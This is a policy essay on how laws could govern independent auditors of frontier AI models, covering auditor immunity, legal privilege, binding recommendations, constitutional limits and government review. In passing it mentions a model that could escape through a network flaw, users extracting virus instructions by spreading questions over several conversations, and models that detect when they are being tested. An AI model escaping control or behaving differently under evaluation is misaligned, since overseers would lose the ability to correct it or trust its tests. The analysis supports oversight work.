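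The outcome is less clear in the original example, where the losses are below the bill's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. If the accident doesn't count as a catastrophic risk materialising, the immunity doesn't apply, and an IVO could face a negligence claim for a $200 million accident but not for one ten times as large.

The case for immunity is that an IVO earning $20 million a year can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer to cover it. Without immunity, there might be no IVOs. Immunity may also make IVOs more willing to assess risky models and to say that a model's safeguards are adequate when they are.

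The immunity removes one reason to be careful, though the IVO could still lose its licence. As a matter of law, an IVO hasn't committed willful misconduct if it acted consistently with its obligations under section 5 and the applicable regulations, guidelines or recommendations. This gives it a reason to complete every required check and keep good records, but less reason to follow up an anomaly outside those checks. The auditors in the breast implant case missed an anomaly of this kind.

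The immunity also appears to stop the developer from making the IVO pay part of the hospitals' damages, even if the developer relied on the IVO's approval of the single barrier. A narrower rule could cap an IVO's liability at the amount of insurance it must carry, or protect it only from claims of ordinary carelessness. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that protect auditors only if they follow established best practices, and that avoid "a liability gap".

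### Sending the audit through lawyers

A developer worried about lawsuits might have its lawyers hire the auditor, then claim that the report is privileged and the hospitals can't demand it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including some work by experts who help lawyers give that advice. A separate rule partly protects documents prepared because the company expects litigation.

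Having a law firm hire the investigator isn't enough to keep a report from the other side in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Target had more success withholding documents after its 2013 breach, because it ran one investigation for business purposes and a separate one to help its lawyers.

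Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. The hospitals can ask an engineer under oath how many barriers the network had, even if they can't read what she told the company's lawyers about it.

Privilege is much harder to claim for a report if Illinois requires the developer to publish a copy or the IVO has to send the report to the Commerce Department, because the developer can't then treat it as a confidential message to its lawyers. Redactions hide details from the public, but a court can order the developer to give the full report to the hospitals' lawyers and require them to keep it confidential. The FRONTIER Act's exemption from freedom of information requests wouldn't prevent such an order. The developer's discussions with its lawyers about how to respond would usually remain privileged.

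Developers may therefore ask their lawyers to arrange a private audit before the official one. This could improve safety if they fix the problems it finds, but if they don't, the frankest description of those problems may stay secret. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access to information they reasonably need, but it doesn't mention privileged documents, and a court would probably want clearer wording before overriding the privilege.

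A developer could also ask the auditor to write less bluntly. "One flaw could let a model escape" might become "the developer could consider strengthening its network". The second version is less useful to the hospitals and to the engineer who has to decide whether the problem is urgent. If the earlier draft comes out during the lawsuit, the change may look like an attempt to hide the danger, which could support punitive damages.

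Some rules make this harder. The IVO's responsible official must certify that its report doesn't omit material information, and both the IVO and the developer must keep supporting materials for at least five years. California's AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, requires reports on covered audits to include remedies for any deficiencies, according to the Mondaq article. Auditors must keep those reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A law could also require auditors to record every change a developer requests.

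Another solution is to limit how courts can use a frank report. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages cases, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI audits might let the hospitals prove that the network had one barrier, but not that the auditor thought this was inadequate. Auditors could then write more freely, but the hospitals would need their own expert to explain why one barrier wasn't enough, and the developer would have less to lose by rejecting good advice.

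## Should auditors' recommendations bind?

A developer that rejects an auditor's advice may be held liable in court, but only after the harm has happened. A law that made the advice binding could require changes before the model is released. Whether such a law would help depends mostly on how well developers can tell good advice from bad, and on who corrects the auditor's mistakes.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 20 days. Its auditor reports that a user can get useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus by spreading the questions over several conversations, so that no single answer looks alarming. The auditor recommends a six-week delay so the developer can build a filter that tracks requests across conversations. The delay would cost $120 million, mostly because a competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer's own biologists think the answers add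 little to what textbooks contain.

The auditor and the developer could disagree in good faith about whether to delay. If an outbreak would cause $500 billion of harm and the auditor thinks six weeks without the filter carry a 1-in-2,000 chance of one, the auditor's estimate of the expected harm is $250 million, which makes the delay worth its cost. If the developer puts the chance at 1 in 50,000, its estimate is only $10 million.

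### Why a developer might refuse good advice

Even if the auditor convinced the developer that 1 in 2,000 was the right figure, the developer might still release on time. Suppose its whole business is worth $40 billion. It can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million, far less than the $120 million cost of waiting. This cap on the developer's losses limits what damages claims can achieve, and it is also a problem for comply-or-explain rules, which work by persuading or embarrassing the developer.

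An advisory system could still influence people who care about more than the company's money. Directors and engineers would be exposed to the outbreak too, and some would resign rather than let the release go ahead. But a legislature can't count on that at every company.

Competition makes refusal more tempting. A developer that waits six weeks alone loses $120 million, but if its competitor waited too, each might lose only $20 million, because customers would have nowhere else to go. Both might therefore welcome a law that made them wait. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar case for a slower industry in September 2026, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. On its own, Anthropic offered outside evaluators desks, badges and "ongoing, employee-like access", but the rest of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments.

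However, a binding recommendation from one company's auditor doesn't make the competitor wait. If the competitor's auditor is satisfied with the competitor's model, the first developer still loses $120 million. A common rule, such as a test that every model must pass before release, would deal with competition much better. The competition argument therefore supports binding standards more than binding advice.

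The developer is also judging its own case, and managers who want to launch may sincerely find the reassuring biologists more convincing than the auditor. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, distrusts arrangements that depend on the companies' goodwill. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), his office complains that President Trump's order on frontier models is purely voluntary and "lacks real teeth".

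Like the developer, an auditor has its own interests, and may recommend too much to protect itself or too little to keep the client. Making its recommendations binding would transfer the decision from one interested party to another. The developer's bias is instead a reason to let someone neutral settle disputes between them.

### Why the auditor might be the wrong one to decide

The people who built the model usually know it better than the auditor. They may know that a recommended filter would also block vaccine researchers or interfere with another safeguard. If recommendations were binding, a developer could also say after an accident that it had only followed the auditor's instructions.

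A law can require a developer to act on outside advice and still keep it responsible, as the EU's offshore rules do for operators. That would be harsh on a developer that followed advice it believed was dangerous, so the law should at least let developers refuse advice that would make the model less safe.

Auditors also make mistakes, and the science they rely on is unsettled. King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, thinks Congress shouldn't write today's technical criteria into the statute because they will soon be wrong. He wants the Commerce Department to step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The conservative newsletter amuse on X cites the Mercatus Center's point that the right audit depends on what a model is used for and that no single audit finds every problem.

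How much these mistakes matter depends partly on the developers' judgement, and the case for making recommendations binding is strongest where that judgement is worst. Suppose auditors recommend delaying ten releases at a cost of $120 million each, and only three of the models have a serious flaw. If the advice is binding, the delays cost $1.2 billion and stop all three flawed releases. If it isn't binding, developers with good judgement might refuse six of the seven mistaken recommendations and only one of the three correct ones. The remaining three delays would then cost $360 million, and one flawed model would be released. Making the advice binding would stop that model for another $840 million, which is worthwhile only if the model's expected harm is greater than that. If the developers would otherwise refuse every recommendation, making the advice binding would stop three flawed models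 at $400 million each.

The last objection is that binding advice would make auditors unelected regulators. According to amuse on X, if an assessor won't say why a model failed, a court or another evaluator has nothing to check. King answers that verifiers would compete for work and could lose their licences. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments would set objectives and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve them.

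King is probably right that no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, but a developer might be happy with a quick and lenient one. Competition among verifiers would therefore help only if the government caught the lenient ones. A duty to give written reasons and a right of appeal address the objection more directly.

### Can Congress give a private auditor this power?

In the United States, a law that made an auditor's recommendations binding might be unconstitutional under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* traces the doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the companies that mined most of the coal, along with representatives of most of the miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this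 down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the competitors who had to follow them.

Congress then passed a new law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

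The US Supreme Court approved a similar division of labour in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries, and a private nonprofit prepares the forecasts that determine how much they owe. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* records a 6–3 vote and describes the nonprofit's role as "non-binding advice". Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) quotes the rule that an agency may take recommendations from private parties if it "retains decision-making power".

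The fund uses a form of adoption by default. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the nonprofit's projections are "deemed approved" if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) takes no action for fourteen days. The challengers complained that the FCC rarely changed the projections. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* reports that the Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC kept the ultimate power to decide.

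Congress could try to copy this for AI by having the auditor send its recommendation to a regulator, which could approve, change or reject it. If the regulator did nothing, the recommendation would bind the developer. The comparison is imperfect because the nonprofit mostly forecasts revenues and expenses, while an AI auditor would judge how much risk is acceptable. The Federalist Society also notes that the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget, whereas a developer would choose its own auditor. It would be legally safer for Congress to require an official to approve each recommendation before it became binding.

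The regulator also needs the power to change the substance of what it reviews. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could check the rules against the statute but couldn't rewrite them. Congress then gave the Commission the power to change the rules, and in 2024 the same court upheld that part of the law.

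The timing of government review matters too. FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred the expulsion until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case, because Alpine could have gone out of business before the review. A three-week hold on one model would rarely do that much damage to a large AI developer, though a veto that lasted for months might.

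An auditor veto without any agency review would be the design most vulnerable to a legal challenge. Courts might still uphold it, since American law already requires much of the electrical equipment used in workplaces to be certified by private laboratories. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal statute under the private nondelegation doctrine since 1936, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in 2025 that she doubted it was a separate constitutional rule. An auditor also has less reason to harm the business it audits than the rival coal companies in the 1936 case had. But an AI auditor weighing benefits against catastrophic risk has no detailed published standard to apply, unlike a laboratory testing a plug.

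### Should findings and recommendations have the same force?

An auditor's finding that a developer broke a clear rule is hard to dispute. If the developer promised twenty days of testing in its framework and its records show four, the law could require it to finish the other sixteen before release unless a regulator excuses it. This would give the auditor very little new power, because the developer already had to keep its promise. The main change is that the developer would need permission to release early, so the state would no longer have to sue afterwards.

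The recommendation to build a filter is different because the auditor could be wrong about how much the model helps, whether the filter would work, or whether restricting access to vetted users would work just as well. It makes sense to give this advice less force, or at least to let someone review it before it binds.

Whether an auditor's statement is a finding or a recommendation isn't a reliable guide to how much legal force it should have. Experts could argue for months over the finding "This model gives real help with a virus", while hardly anyone could object to the recommendation "Run the sixteen missing days". A legislature should instead ask how clear the rule is, how good the evidence is, and how bad the outcome would be if the auditor were right. A worrying but uncertain finding about a virus might justify a short hold for more tests, but it wouldn't justify withdrawing the model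 for a year.

If findings about clear rules carried more force, developers would have another reason to write vague frameworks, so the regulator would have to set some minimum requirements itself. The regulator should also be able to excuse trivial breaches, such as a single missed day of testing.

### One delayed release under four designs

The table applies four designs to the dispute over the virus instructions. The auditor reports on day 0, the developer planned to release on day 20, and the recommended delay would end on day 62. The deadlines are invented.

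| Design | Who decides | Earliest release | Who answers for a mistake | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, with publication within 30 days | The developer | Day 20 | The developer | Publish the warning after the release |
| Comply or explain, with reasons due in 14 days | The developer | Day 20 | The developer, and a court can read its reasons | Give vague reasons, or promise to "assess" the problem |
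| Adoption by default, with 7 days to appeal and 21 to decide | The regulator, if the developer appeals | Day 28 if the appeal succeeds, otherwise day 62 | The regulator for its ruling, the developer for its model | Appeal everything and bury the regulator in documents |
| Auditor veto | The auditor | Day 62, or later if the auditor still isn't satisfied | Perhaps nobody, if the law makes the auditor immune | Hire a lenient auditor beforehand |

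Under the advisory design, customers could read the warning ten days after they started using the model. Publishing it before the release would be better, but the public version couldn't explain how to get the instructions, so a customer might not realise how serious the problem was.

Comply or explain does not delay a release. It also commits the developer to a claim, such as that its biologists found the model's answers no more useful than a textbook. This works best if the law also requires the test results, so that the auditor can say publicly whether they support the claim. But the developer with the $40 billion business could still write an excellent explanation and release a model that it privately thought was too dangerous.

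Adoption by default gives the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release. A developer that wins its appeal still loses eight days, which cost about $23 million at the same daily rate, and generally couldn't recover that money from the government. The auditor may also recommend too much, expecting the regulator to correct it. The regulator could discourage this by publishing how often it overturns each auditor's advice.

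The regulator would need enough experts to decide appeals quickly. If five developers each received two reports a year, with six recommendations per report, they would receive 60 recommendations a year. If they appealed half of them, the regulator would have to decide a case about every twelve days. The law could reduce the number of appeals by applying the default only to the most serious recommendations.

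The law would also have to specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If the recommendation stays in force, an understaffed regulator can block a release by doing nothing. If it lapses, the developer has a reason to stall the regulator.

A veto is the quickest way to stop a release, because the auditor doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it settles disputes poorly, since the auditor doesn't pay the $120 million and could keep asking for more tests. A legislature could keep some of the speed by letting the auditor hold a release for ten days and requiring a regulator to approve any longer hold. Even the short hold might face a constitutional challenge, but much less would be at stake than with a full veto.

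In this dispute, adoption by default seems the best of the four options if the regulator can decide within three weeks. The possible harm is enormous, the evidence is disputed, and a short delay is acceptable. For lower-stakes disagreements, such as how to word a risk assessment, comply-or-explain is probably enough.

### Should the government review the model itself?

Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, review powerful AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look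 for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, so those recommendations would have far more force than an IVO's. But a developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline. This would protect developers from an agency that never answers, though a badly staffed agency might let dangerous models through.

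Government review largely avoids the private delegation problem, because a public body would make the decision. The NSA can also use classified information about what foreign governments and criminals are trying to do. Gottheimer says outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

His bill has weaknesses too. A developer that made six substantial modifications in a year, one after another, would spend 180 days waiting for reviews, or 360 with extensions. An intelligence agency might have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, so it isn't a completely neutral judge. And a review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

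Some advocates of stricter rules want a public body to set a safety standard. Before every release, each of the ten or twelve largest developers would have to show an independent auditor that its model met the standard. The auditor would contribute expertise, but the regulator would decide whether to block a release that failed. Competitors would face the same standard, which answers the competition argument better than company-by-company advice does. The hardest part would be writing the standard. The advocates admit that they don't know what probability of disaster should stop a release, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

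Senators have considered a similar power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to combine it with a duty of care for AI companies and to override state AI laws.

A government with the power to block releases could abuse it. The Cato Institute praises the voluntary White House Accord for letting developers choose auditors without government licences, but complains that it doesn't say when officials may intervene or what penalties they may use. Cato fears that the government could punish companies with little justification, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This is a good argument for clear legal limits and quick court review, which would matter just as much if the government were enforcing a private auditor's advice.

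### Too few auditors, and the developer pays them

Every design needs people who understand frontier models well enough to criticise them, and most of those people work for the developers. amuse on X compares the problem to bridge inspection in a city where only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has much the same effect as a ban.

The effect of a shortage of auditors depends on how much force their recommendations have. Suppose one team can complete three assessments a year. Five developers that each need two assessments a year would require four teams. If each developer also needed an auditor's consent for four releases a year, and each consent took a full assessment, the twenty extra assessments would raise the requirement to ten teams. A shortage would make reports late or shallow under an advisory system, but would delay the release of finished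 models if auditors had a veto.

The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for this. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the duty to retain an IVO starts no earlier than a year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". An IVO can also subcontract specialised work to, for example, a biology laboratory. But one IVO with room for one client would be enough to start that one-year period for every very large developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Government Accountability Office would report on the auditor market every year, which amuse on X calls useful but late. The newsletter also proposes publishing waiting times and perhaps letting developers take valid evidence from one evaluator to the next, so that changing auditors wouldn't mean repeating a year's work.

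Relying on the government moves the shortage there. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" at the Commerce Department. An office like that couldn't decide an appeal every twelve days and might approve whatever the auditors recommended.

Large companies may cope with a shortage of auditors more easily than small ones. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and amuse on X suspects that established companies like rules their rivals can't afford. The FRONTIER Act reduces the danger to smaller rivals by requiring IVOs only for very large developers, but a small company could still struggle to hire an auditor if the largest developers had booked them all.

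Letting developers pay their own auditors becomes a bigger problem as the auditors' recommendations gain force. If a developer can ignore its auditor, a lenient one spares it little more than embarrassment. If the auditor can delay a release, a lenient one could save the developer $120 million in a single dispute, several times what an audit might cost. The Gujarat experiment suggests paying auditors from a central fund, assigning them at random and checking some of their work. But random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. If there are only three firms, and one used to advise the developer and another is fully booked, only one can be assigned.
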